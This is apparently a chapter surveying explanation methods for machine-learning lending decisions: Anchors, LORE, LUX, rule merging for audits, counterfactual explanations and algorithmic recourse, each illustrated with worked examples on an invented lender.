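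In a classifier trained on data from Lending Club, a loan website, one anchor was a credit score of at most 649, which was enough for the classifier to predict a bad loan. For middling scores, the anchor also included the size of the loan. Another classifier predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again. One of its anchors combined being male, black and unmarried with having one to five earlier offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that this classifier would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

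They also tested whether anchors carry over to new cases, using three datasets and three kinds of classifier. On average, the anchors gave the right answer for 93 to 99.7 percent of the new cases they covered. A simulated user who applied LIME's linear explanations to every new case was right for only 66 to 81 percent. But a single anchor covered only 1 to 29 percent of cases. On the data about released prisoners, it took ten well-chosen anchors to cover about half of one classifier's cases.

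Human readers showed a similar trade-off. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a classifier's outputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On the census data, after seeing one anchor, the students made predictions for only 43 percent of cases, but every prediction was right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89 percent of cases and were right 68 percent of the time. After two explanations, 87 percent of their predictions were right with anchors and 90 percent with LIME. On the prison data, the two methods tied on this measure after one explanation, and anchors led by 96 to 73 percent after two. With so few students, the time saved is probably the more reliable result, since predictions took less time with anchors in every comparison.

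Anchors work worst near the decision boundary, where explanations matter a great deal to people who only just missed out. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man in the census data whose chance of earning over $50,000 the classifier put at 57 percent. His anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded features. It is accurate but reveals little except that almost any change could flip the result.

### LORE: breeding neighbours on both sides

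An applicant who wants a different decision also needs rules that lead to that decision. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method designed to provide them. LORE fits a decision tree to a neighbourhood of the case and extracts one rule for the actual decision and a set of counterfactual rules for the opposite one. The tree can learn where the decision changes only if the neighbourhood contains enough cases with each decision. LIME's random copies of the case don't ensure this, since nearly all of them may get the same decision.

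LORE produces its neighbours with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the best. It runs the search twice, with a different fitness function each time:

fitness₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

fitness≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

I[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Fitness₌ is highest for files close to the applicant's that get the same answer, and fitness≠ is highest for close files that get the opposite answer. The last term keeps exact copies of the applicant's file from getting the top score. Suppose that raising the refused applicant's income to 35 produces a file at distance 0.05, and the lender grants that loan. The new file scores 1.95 on fitness≠ and 0.95 on fitness₌, while the applicant's own file scores 0 on fitness≠ and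 1 on fitness₌.

Each run starts with 500 copies of the case and goes through ten generations. In every generation, the algorithm selects the fittest copies, swaps some feature values between random pairs, and replaces other values with random draws from the available records. The two runs together produce 1,000 neighbours, ideally half on each side of the decision boundary. The algorithm has to query the black box again in every generation, so a single explanation takes about 10,000 queries.

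The distance function affects which alternatives LORE keeps. LORE weights categorical and numerical features by how many there are of each, so with three features, adding a guarantor moves a file by a third of the maximum distance. That file scores 1.67 on fitness≠, compared with 1.95 for a file with a higher income. If the selection removes most files with a guarantor, the tree is unlikely to test for one, and the applicant may never learn of that option. Guidotti and colleagues found little difference between three distance functions on German credit data, but the problem could still arise for a lender like this one.

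### From the tree to advice

In Guidotti and colleagues' example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule for the refusal: age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900. To find the counterfactual rules, LORE takes every path that ends in "grant" and counts how many of its conditions the applicant fails to meet.

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant breaks |
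|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 (income) |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 (job) |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 (age and job) |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 (age and income) |

LORE keeps the paths on which the applicant fails the fewest conditions, so the applicant receives two counterfactual rules, one with a higher income and one with a different job. The paper gives the outcome of both as "deny", a misprint for "grant". LORE also turns each rule into a concrete file by moving the feature that fails the condition just past the threshold, for example to an income slightly above 900.

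Counting conditions treats an extra 100 of income and a change of occupation as equally large steps. It can also produce counterfactual rules that nobody could follow. In another example, based on COMPAS defendants, Guidotti and colleagues give a rule that assigns high risk to African-American repeat offenders aged 39 or under. The counterfactuals are being over 40 and being Native American. A defendant can't act on either, but an auditor would learn from the second that the classifier responds to race.

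### How often the advice works

The original tests, from 2018, used census records, COMPAS defendants and German credit applicants. For each dataset, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network as black boxes, then compared LORE's trees with them on several measures.

The trees agreed with the black boxes on 96.2 percent of the cases they were supposed to explain, which the paper calls the hit rate, and gave a different answer for roughly one person in 26. Fidelity was 0.993, where 1 is perfect agreement, but Guidotti and colleagues calculated it on the same neighbours they had used to train the tree. It shows that the trees fitted those neighbours well, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do on new ones.

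When the researchers built the files that the counterfactual rules recommended and ran the black box on them, it agreed with the tree on only 0.588 of them, a much lower figure. This figure matters most to an applicant, because someone who followed such advice exactly would have had about a 4 in 10 chance of getting the same decision again. Other ways of generating the neighbours did worse, at 0.349 to 0.501, so the genetic search helped.

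A tree with high fidelity can still give poor advice, because most neighbours don't lie exactly on the boundary, while the recommended file lies just past the tree's estimate of it. Suppose the refused applicant's closest neighbours include a refusal at an income of 33 and a grant at 36. The tree might put its threshold halfway, at 34.5. It would classify both neighbours correctly, but an applicant who raised their income to just above 34.5 would still be refused, because the real threshold is 35. A bank could prevent this particular failure by running the recommended file through its own system before giving the advice, which takes only one query.

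LORE's explanations were more stable than those of Anchors. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same cases ten times and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, with 1 for identical sets. For support vector machines on the German data, the overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. For neural networks it was 0.69 and 0.53. Even LORE could therefore give the same applicant noticeably different reasons if it was run again.

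### What the successors changed

The Pisa group later released a stable and actionable version of LORE. It generates several neighbourhoods instead of one, five by default, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one. This reduces the randomness, and explanations varied less from run to run and between similar people. But the method is slow, taking more than five minutes per explanation on average in the group's tests.

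The new version also accepts a list of features that can't change, such as age or sex, and drops any counterfactual rule that would change them. If the clerk has ruled out changing jobs, only the rule about income remains. The remaining rules tend to require more changes, because the filter sometimes removes the rules that require the fewest. The new version also runs the black box on each concrete file before recommending it, and withholds the file if the decision stays the same.

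Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, object to LORE's invented neighbours. In their experiments, trees trained on these neighbours contained "phantom branches" that no real record reaches. A counterfactual rule from such a branch may describe a person who could not exist. Their alternative, LUX, builds the neighbourhood mainly from real records. It adds groups of similar records near the decision boundary and creates artificial ones only where the black box is uncertain or one class has too few records. It also uses SHAP values to decide which features the tree should split on.

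LUX allows slanted conditions that combine two features. For the lender, it could use "income minus debt is below 25" as a single condition, which avoids the exceptions that the simple thresholds produce. Slanted conditions are hard to read as text, so LUX draws them as plots. In a study with 19 participants who knew some data science, however, those given plots scored about the same on the tasks as those given only text. Several participants complained about missing context, such as meaningful feature names, which neither format provided.

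Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE, Anchors and EXPLAN on 57 datasets. LUX had the best average rank for fidelity, at 3.40 where 4 is best, ahead of LORE at 2.54 and Anchors at 1.58. It also ranked first for simplicity, but for coverage it was level with Anchors and barely ahead of LORE. Ranks don't show the size of the differences between methods, so an applicant can't use them to judge how far to trust a LUX rule. LUX also needs a good supply of real records, which a bank has but an outside investigator who can only send queries usually doesn't.

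### Merging local rules into a global account

An auditor who wants to understand the whole lender could collect a rule for every past applicant, but the list would soon become too long to read. To shorten it by merging similar rules, Pedreschi and colleagues measure the distance between two rules by the records that the rules cover, not by their wording. In their trial they used the Jaccard distance:

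distance = 1 − (records both rules cover) / (records at least one rule covers)

Suppose the anchor example has 80 applicants, so that each combination of income and debt includes four people without a guarantor. One local rule refuses people without a guarantor who have an income of at most 30 and a debt of at least 10. Another refuses those with an income of at most 40 and a debt of at least 20. Each rule covers 24 people, and 16 people fall under both. Together the rules cover 32 people, so the distance between them is 1 − 16/32 = 0.5. A third rule, which refuses people without a guarantor who have an income of at most 20, is further from both, at distances of 0.57 and 0.75, respectively, so it stays separate for now.

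The simplest merged rule that includes both applies to people with an income of at most 40, a debt of at least 10 and no guarantor. It covers 36 people, but the lender accepts four of them, those with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Merging the rules therefore gives the auditor one fewer rule to read but adds four mistakes.

A richer rule language can avoid these mistakes. Pedreschi and colleagues suggest rules with a variable threshold. For the lender, the merged rule could be "refuse if income is at most a and debt is at least a − 20, for some a between 30 and 40". Anyone who satisfies it has an income at most 20 above their debt, so the rule makes no mistakes. It also suggests that the lender is using the difference between income and debt, a quantity that appears in none of its records. However, more expressive rules are harder for both people and computers to reason with.

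The procedure merges the two closest rules, then the next closest pair, and continues until one rule remains. This produces a merge tree with all the local rules at the bottom and a single very general rule at the top. Cutting the tree at any height gives a set of rules, and lower cuts give longer, more faithful sets. Pedreschi and colleagues score each possible cut with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fidelity and penalises the number of rules, and choose the cut with the best score.

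Pedreschi and colleagues tested merging on the COMPAS defendants and reduced about 600 LORE rules to about 50. They report that fidelity remained comparable to that of the full collection and of a single tree trained on all the data, but they describe the trial as preliminary and the design as a first attempt. The 50 rules are also harder to read than their number suggests, because several can apply to one defendant and disagree. The method settles these conflicts by weighted voting, so a reader who wants to know what the rules imply for one person has to find all the rules that apply and add up their weighted votes.

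Merged rules also keep the weaknesses of the local rules. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) notes that separately generated explanations may be inconsistent for similar people, which makes a global account built from them harder to understand and trust. If two runs of LORE can give the same applicant different rules, some of the variety in the collected rules comes from sampling rather than from the lender's decisions.

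Later methods also build up from single cases. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX as combining similar local explanations level by level. The paper argues for explaining the model for a group of cases, which falls between explaining a single case and explaining the whole model. A bank's auditor, for instance, might want such an explanation for first-time borrowers.

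*CFIRE* (2025) starts from local explanations of any kind, such as lists of important features. It looks for combinations of features that often appear together in these lists and builds rules using only those combinations. Black boxes can be equally accurate on the same task while relying on different features, so a method that explains one of them well may fail on another. The researchers tested CFIRE on 50 high-performing black boxes for each task and found that it worked well across them.

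### Why not train one global tree?

A more direct approach is to train a single tree as a global surrogate. Guidotti and colleagues compared such a tree with LORE's local trees. On the COMPAS data, the global tree agreed with the black boxes on 90.2 percent of cases, and the local trees on 94.2 percent. On the German credit data, the figures were 88.0 and 92.5 percent. The global tree for COMPAS was also 12 questions deep, while the local trees averaged fewer than 5, so the global tree's rules could be much longer.

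The comparison is somewhat unfair to the global tree, because on the German data it learned from only 200 records, whereas LORE generated 1,000 neighbours for each person. The researchers could have used the black box to label many more invented records for the global tree.

A global tree can also predict a refusal correctly but be wrong about what would reverse it, and more data might not fix this. Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) describe the problem in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, a bank rejects a 27-year-old with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. Cutting the debt to 20,000 would not change the decision, but raising the salary to 70,000 would. They count a global model as consistent for this applicant only if it correctly predicts the outcome for the original application, the one with less debt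 and the one with the higher salary.

To improve consistency, Pedapati and colleagues turn each local explanation into a condition that combines a few features, then train a small tree or another readable model on these conditions instead of the original features. They report that these models were more consistent with the local explanations than models from other approaches, and performed similarly to models trained on the original data. Consistency matters to a bank that gives applicants local advice and regulators a global summary, because the two documents may otherwise contradict each other.

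*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) also builds the global account directly, but lets the answer vary within a region. It queries the black box at points spread evenly over the whole range of the features. It then divides that range into box-shaped regions and keeps splitting them until a linear model fits well inside each one or too few points are left. To explain the decision on one applicant, it finds the applicant's region and reads off the model's coefficients, with no further queries. The region's edges also show how far the explanation applies, which LIME leaves unclear.

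Visani and colleagues compared GLEAMS with SHAP and LIME by measuring how closely each method's ranking of features matched their importance to nearby predictions, with 1 for a perfect match. For a neural network that rated wines, GLEAMS scored 0.77, SHAP 0.53 and LIME 0.51. For a network that predicted house prices, GLEAMS scored −0.19, SHAP 0.82 and LIME 0.63. Visani and colleagues attribute GLEAMS's lower score to the larger number of features, which makes the surface harder to cover with a limited number of points. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous, so it couldn't handle the lender's question about a guarantor.

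### Finding indirect discrimination

Rules have an advantage over attributions when an auditor wants to bring in outside facts, because conclusions follow from combining them. Pedreschi and colleagues use the case of Amazon, which in 2016 used software to choose the areas of the United States that would get free same-day delivery. The software left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included. Race need not appear anywhere in such a system. An explanation of a single decision would only give a rule such as:

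postcode = c → no free delivery

Census data can supply a background fact:

postcode = c → minority neighbourhood

If the same holds for many postcodes, the auditor can combine the pairs into a general rule:

minority neighbourhood → no free delivery

The strength of this rule depends on all the neighbourhoods, not only the ones that prompted the suspicion. Suppose a city has 20 postcodes, 5 of them minority neighbourhoods. If the software excludes 4 of those 5 and only 1 of the other 15, the general rule holds in 80 percent of minority neighbourhoods, while the exclusion rate elsewhere is about 7 percent. If it excludes 12 of the other 15 instead of 1, the rate is 80 percent everywhere and the rule is no evidence of unequal treatment.

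Few postcodes are home to only one group, but the auditor can still calculate limits on the refusal rate for a minority. Suppose 1,000 people in a postcode apply for a loan, 800 of them belong to a minority, and a lender refuses 900. The records don't include ethnicity, so the auditor doesn't know how many of the 100 successful applicants belonged to the minority. If all of them did, the lender refused 700 of the 800 minority applicants, or 87.5 percent. If none did, it refused all 800. The refusal rate for minority applicants therefore lies between 87.5 and 100 percent.

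A rule found this way describes a pattern but doesn't establish its cause. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore want measures of causal validity as well as statistical ones, and they note that causation is central to discrimination cases in court.

The merging step can also hide the discrimination an auditor is looking for. A score that balances fidelity against the number of rules applies the same penalty to a rule about 20 people as to one about 2,000, but the smaller rule adds much less fidelity. If the software treats one small neighbourhood differently, the best-scoring cut may absorb that exception into a more general rule. The auditor therefore has good reason to combine the background facts with the local rules before merging the rules.

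## Counterfactual explanations and advice on how to change a decision

LORE takes its counterfactual rules from a decision tree that only approximates the lender's system. Another approach is to use the system's own outputs to find the smallest change to the applicant's file that would turn the refusal into an approval.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this approach for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender turns down someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper sets out three purposes for explanations: to help the person understand the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better result from the same system in future.

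For the invented lender, a single sentence can serve all three: "With a debt of 5 instead of 10, you would have received the loan." The applicant learns that debt mattered. An applicant who really owes only 5 can contest the error, and one who does owe 10 has a target. The applicant doesn't need to understand the lender's formula, and the lender doesn't have to disclose it.

Wachter and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosophy of knowledge that a fact explains someone's belief if they would not hold the belief were the fact different. If somebody trusts a colleague only because the colleague is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, although it has no bearing on honesty. A counterfactual about a lender's decision can likewise be true even if the change it describes has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

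### How the search works

Let x be the applicant's file, b(x) the black box's output and y′ the output the applicant wants. The search looks for a new file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the new file's output misses the target, and the second is the distance between the new file and the real one. λ sets the balance between them. The explainer starts from a random x′, adjusts it step by step to reduce the sum, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. A search can get stuck at a file with a lower sum than similar files but not the lowest overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points.

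Suppose the lender's system returns income minus debt, with a target of 25, instead of a yes or no. Only income can change, and each extra thousand counts as a distance of 0.1. If the rise in income is a, in thousands, the sum is λ(a − 5)² + 0.1a, which is smallest at a = 5 − 0.05/λ. The recommended rise is 4.5 when λ is 0.1, 4.95 when λ is 1, and 4.995 when λ is 10. It approaches 5 as λ grows but never reaches it, so an applicant who followed the advice exactly would be refused again. The explainer therefore has to round up or aim slightly past the threshold.

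The search also relies on small changes to the file producing small changes in the system's output. If the system returns only "grant" or "refuse", most small changes leave the answer the same, so they don't show which direction is better. An outsider then has to try many files instead, as LORE's genetic algorithm does.

### The distance measure decides which change is closest

The refused applicant could have obtained the loan with 5 more income, 5 less debt or a guarantor. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how d compares a thousand of income with a thousand of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest

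d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between customers' values and the median value. The formula divides by MADₖ, so a change counts for less if the feature varies widely among the lender's customers. If only one customer in five has a guarantor, the MAD for that feature is zero and the formula fails. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count a change of category as a distance of 1, and the table below does the same.

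| Change | Income MAD 10, debt MAD 4 | Income MAD 4, debt MAD 10 | Both MADs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Debt down 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Guarantor added | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three changes is the closest in one column, even though the applicant and the lender's rule are the same in every column and only the other customers differ.

Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged. In the first column, changing income by a thousand adds 0.1 to the total and changing debt by a thousand adds 0.25. Both close the gap equally fast, so the solution with the smallest total changes only income. Squaring the differences tends to spread the change, so the applicant would have to change both income and debt. With equal weights, changing each by 2.5 gives a total of 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, while changing only one of them by 5 gives 25.

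Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, a student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an average of 8.4, and another would have needed −1.6, both impossible values. With the MAD-weighted distance, every grade average stayed the same and the LSAT scores changed instead. The first student's score went from 18.3 to 34.9.

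The search at first gave race fractional values such as 0.3. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once for each permitted value and kept the closer result. For both black students among their five examples, the closest counterfactual included being white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though the same network made their predictions. A counterfactual that doesn't mention a feature therefore doesn't show that the system ignores it.

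### Realistic cases and several options

The smallest change that would alter a decision can be useless as advice. A very similar search produces adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier assigns to a different class after alterations people barely notice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these images lie just outside the space of real ones, and conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original case. Later methods also aim for few changes, offer several options and avoid changing fixed traits.

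DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once by minimising

average miss + λ₁ · average distance − λ₂ · diversity

The miss is zero once a file is safely past the threshold, so it does not push the search towards larger changes than necessary. Two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other have a diversity of 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. A pair of suggestions in which one raises income and the other lowers debt is therefore better than a pair with incomes of 35 and 36. To limit the number of changes, DiCE then reverses minor changes to numerical features for as long as the outcome stays favourable. Users can also fix a feature or limit its range.

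In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions reversed the decision, even when researchers requested ten at a time. Methods without the diversity term produced fewer valid and distinct suggestions as the number requested grew. However, DiCE's suggestions were further from the original case.

Some suggestions were also impossible to follow. One classifier predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education earned no more than $50,000. To reverse the prediction, DiCE proposed that she have a master's degree and be 65, married and male. Another option was to go to professional school, get married and work 57 hours a week. Marriage probably appears because married people in the data tend to earn more. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to rule out changes they can't make. They also propose filtering out combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age,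 that break known causal rules.

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) recommends only cases that exist in the data. It also requires a feasible path to the recommended case, because a low-skilled mortgage applicant may find it hard to double their salary without first gaining skills. FACE links cases that are close to each other and removes links that would require an impossible change, such as getting younger. It then looks for the shortest path from the applicant to a case that the system accepts with enough confidence and that has enough similar cases around it.

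The weighted length of a link is the distance between its two records multiplied by a factor that is larger where data are scarce. In the paper's first experiment, the factor is minus the logarithm of the density. A direct path that covers a distance of 5 through a region with density 0.05 therefore has a weighted length of 5 × 3.0 = 15. A detour that covers a distance of 10 through a region with density 0.5 has a weighted length of 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, so FACE selects the detour.

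A path through many records is still weak evidence that one person could follow it, because the records may belong to different people, none of whom moved from one stage to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a smooth series of real images. Neither test shows how well the paths would work for loan applicants.

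### Do people agree with the usual measures?

Researchers often judge counterfactuals by computed measures, such as the number of changes or the distance from the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with ratings from 167 people. The 85 counterfactuals concerned whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is or whether a patient has heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score.

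Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with quality. This measure is high when a counterfactual is much closer to known cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. Its correlation with quality was 0.31, accounting for about 9 percent of the variation. The other six measures had correlations weaker than 0.1. Combining measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and even the best kind did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating.

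Liedeker and colleagues also conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, with no clear pattern for heart disease. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and the paper does not mention reversing it.

With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals came from one method, and the participants had no personal stake in the decisions. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that counterfactuals with better scores on these measures are better explanations.

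### From a changed record to an action

A counterfactual describes a record that differs from the applicant's, but to get recourse the applicant has to act. Sometimes they only need to report a fact the lender never asked about, such as a guarantor they already have. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, study decisions that lenders make with incomplete information. Their method chooses which information to request next, based on how much it would add to the explanation relative to the cost of obtaining it.

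Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that advice of this kind depends on four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- A change in a feature corresponds clearly to an action.
- The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- Advice about one decision can ignore the rest of a person's life.
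- The system stays the same over time, responds in a consistent direction and has only two possible outcomes.

The table of distances illustrates the problem with a common scale. In Barocas and colleagues' example, a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure shows which change is easier for the applicant. They would rather measure how much money, effort or time a change would take the person.

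Ustun and colleagues developed an early tool for finding actions that people can take. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe it as a toolkit for linear models based on integer programming, a technique for choosing the best combination of whole-number steps. According to *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024), the toolkit rules out changes to immutable features. It can also show how difficult recourse is across a population. Suppose the refused applicant can earn at most 3 more, pay off at most 1 of the debt and find no guarantor. The largest difference between income and debt that the applicant can reach is 24, so they have no recourse, even though an income of 35 would have secured the loan.

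### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues argued that recourse must also account for how features affect each other. In their approach, an action sets one or more features to new values, and a causal model calculates what happens to the others (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*).

Suppose the refused applicant puts part of any extra income towards debt, so that each extra 1 of income cuts the debt by 0.25. After a rise of a, the difference between income and debt is

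(30 + a) − (10 − 0.25a) = 20 + 1.25a

This reaches 25 when a is 4, with an income of 34 and a debt of 9. A search that holds the debt at 10 would return an income rise of 5.

This answer comes from a causal model in which debt equals u − 0.25 × income, where u stands for everything else about this applicant that affects debt. The applicant's current debt of 10 and income of 30 give u = 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. If income rises to 34, debt falls to 17.5 − 8.5 = 9.

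Here the simpler advice slightly overstates the change needed, but it could also understate it. Suppose a better-paid job requires a car loan, so that each extra 1 of income adds 0.25 to the debt. A rise of 5 then gives an income of 35 and a debt of 11.25. The difference is only 23.75, so the lender refuses again. This applicant would need a rise of about 6.7.

Barocas and colleagues describe a similar trap at a lender that considers both income and time in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their time in the job, and may still be refused. Staying in the job until they get a raise would improve both, so a smaller increase in income could be enough. An applicant who is advised only to raise their income, and doesn't know that the lender considers time in the job, has no reason to avoid switching.

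Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out of their method because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and it is reasonable to treat such mistakes as independent, since a wrong entry for income need not affect the entry for debt. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a weaker one of using them to advise people how to change it, because changing one thing in real life often changes others. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of methods that work on any model, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) conclude that the main algorithms lack a causal foundation and can present spurious correlations as explanations.

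### Advice for a particular person

Even a correct causal model doesn't show what is feasible for a particular applicant. In one of Barocas and colleagues' examples, an applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If it would take six months of gruelling work to get the raise, the applicant might as well wait. Someone who needs credit now and can quickly find a better-paid job should take that job. Needs unrelated to credit also affect the choice. A person who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job is unlikely to turn the job down because a lender rewards long employment.

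Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants which features they can't change before generating any advice, so that the system leaves those features alone. Applicants can also rank the remaining features by difficulty, and the system then penalizes changes to the harder ones more heavily.

Budde and colleagues tested this on partly artificial loan data in which people could change at most four features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. They counted a profile as plausible if it was at least as likely in the data as the person's current one. An exact solver was given the true causal relationships and could recommend only plausible profiles. A faster solver, based on neural networks, favoured plausible profiles but was not restricted to them.

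| Features each person can change | Exact solver: advice reverses the decision | Fast solver: advice reverses the decision | Fast solver: profile is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When people could change only two features, the exact solver failed nearly half the time. The fast solver almost always found a recommendation, but more than half of the profiles it recommended were implausible. An applicant who received only the fast solver's advice might not realise how unusual the profile was. Ranking features caused less severe problems, but the solver still sometimes recommended changing the features that people liked least.

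Budde and colleagues generated the applicants' constraints at random, so these percentages don't show how many real applicants lack recourse. The shortage may be worse for poorer people. Budde and colleagues quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's concern that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but have the least time, money and energy to pursue it.

Personal advice also makes unfair treatment harder to spot. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) imagine two refused applicants with comparable finances. One is told that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, and the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. Ezzeddine and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias and train their system to give similar people similar advice. But personalisation should also produce such differences if the applicants have different constraints.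 A bank that records each applicant's stated constraints could show whether the difference came from their answers or from the system's search for advice.

### When the model changes before the applicant returns

An applicant may need a year to raise their income, and lenders routinely retrain their models. If the invented lender raised its requirement from 25 to 27 in the meantime, it would again refuse an applicant who came back with an income of 35 and a debt of 10. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who made the recommended changes would receive the loan even if the model had since changed. This would protect applicants, but lenders would have to honour old terms even after a recession made the loans riskier. They might respond by asking for larger changes from the start.

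A technical alternative is to add a safety margin to the advice. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from the observation that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set. ElliCE looks for the closest case that every model in an approximation of the set would accept. For a linear model with weights θ and an acceptance threshold t, the new case x′ has to satisfy

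θ · x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the current model's score, and the square root is the safety margin. The margin grows with ε, which sets how much worse a replacement model may fit the data. The matrix H describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change.

Suppose the invented lender might replace its rule with "income minus w times debt is at least 25", for some w between 0.8 and 1.2. The old advice to raise income to 35 fails if w is 1.2, because 35 − 12 is only 23. To qualify for any w in that range, the applicant needs an income of 37, a rise of 7 instead of 5. Paying off debt instead takes about 5.8 rather than 5, because lower debt also reduces the effect of the uncertain weight. Turbal and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, protection against a larger set of models always requires a larger change.

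The extra protection can be large. Turbal and colleagues tested neural networks on diabetes data and counted how often a recommended case kept its favourable result under every alternative model. When they produced the alternatives by retraining from different random starting points, 98 percent of ElliCE's recommendations kept it, compared with 86 percent for ROAR and 48 percent for PROPLACE, two earlier methods. When they instead altered the model's weights to find very different models, the figures were 98 percent for ElliCE, 31 percent for ROAR and 8 percent for PROPLACE. In that test, however, ElliCE's recommendations were about 70 percent further from the original case than ROAR's.

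These tests covered alternative models that fit the same data, so they don't show whether the advice would still work if there were a recession, new customers or a stricter lending policy. Applicants could rely on the advice in those cases only if the lender promised to honor it.

An applicant can also overshoot, even if the model stays the same. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. Someone who waited too long to reapply could be no better off. Lenders can prevent this by requiring the model to respond to each feature in a consistent direction.

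### Getting the loan without becoming a better borrower

The refused applicant could borrow 5 from a friend and pay off half of the recorded debt. The lender would see a debt of 5 and grant the loan, although the applicant would still owe 10 in total. Barocas and colleagues regard this kind of gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. The lender assumes that people will lower their debt by saving or earning more, but the recorded debt can also fall in other ways.

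An applicant can also follow the advice honestly and be no more able to repay. If a classifier favours married people only because they tended to repay in the past, getting married may change its prediction without changing anything about the applicant's finances. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that a recommended case just past the decision boundary, or in a region with little data, may carry a high risk of default. An applicant who gets a loan by following such advice could be left with a debt they can't pay, and the lender could lose money too.

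FACE's requirements for confidence and density reduce this risk, but they don't establish that the recommended change causes people to repay. Barocas and colleagues argue that the only way to prevent gaming is to build the model from features that directly affect the outcome. This would restrict which models lenders could use, whereas counterfactuals are appealing partly because they work with any model.

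### Which true answer the lender gives

The refused applicant has three simple options, and a lender could truthfully mention only one of them. It might mention only the guarantor, who would give it someone else to pursue if the applicant defaults. It might also explain how to qualify for a loan with a high interest rate without saying that a different change would qualify the applicant for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues warn that without standards, lenders can choose the interest rate that maximises their profit and then explain how to qualify for it.

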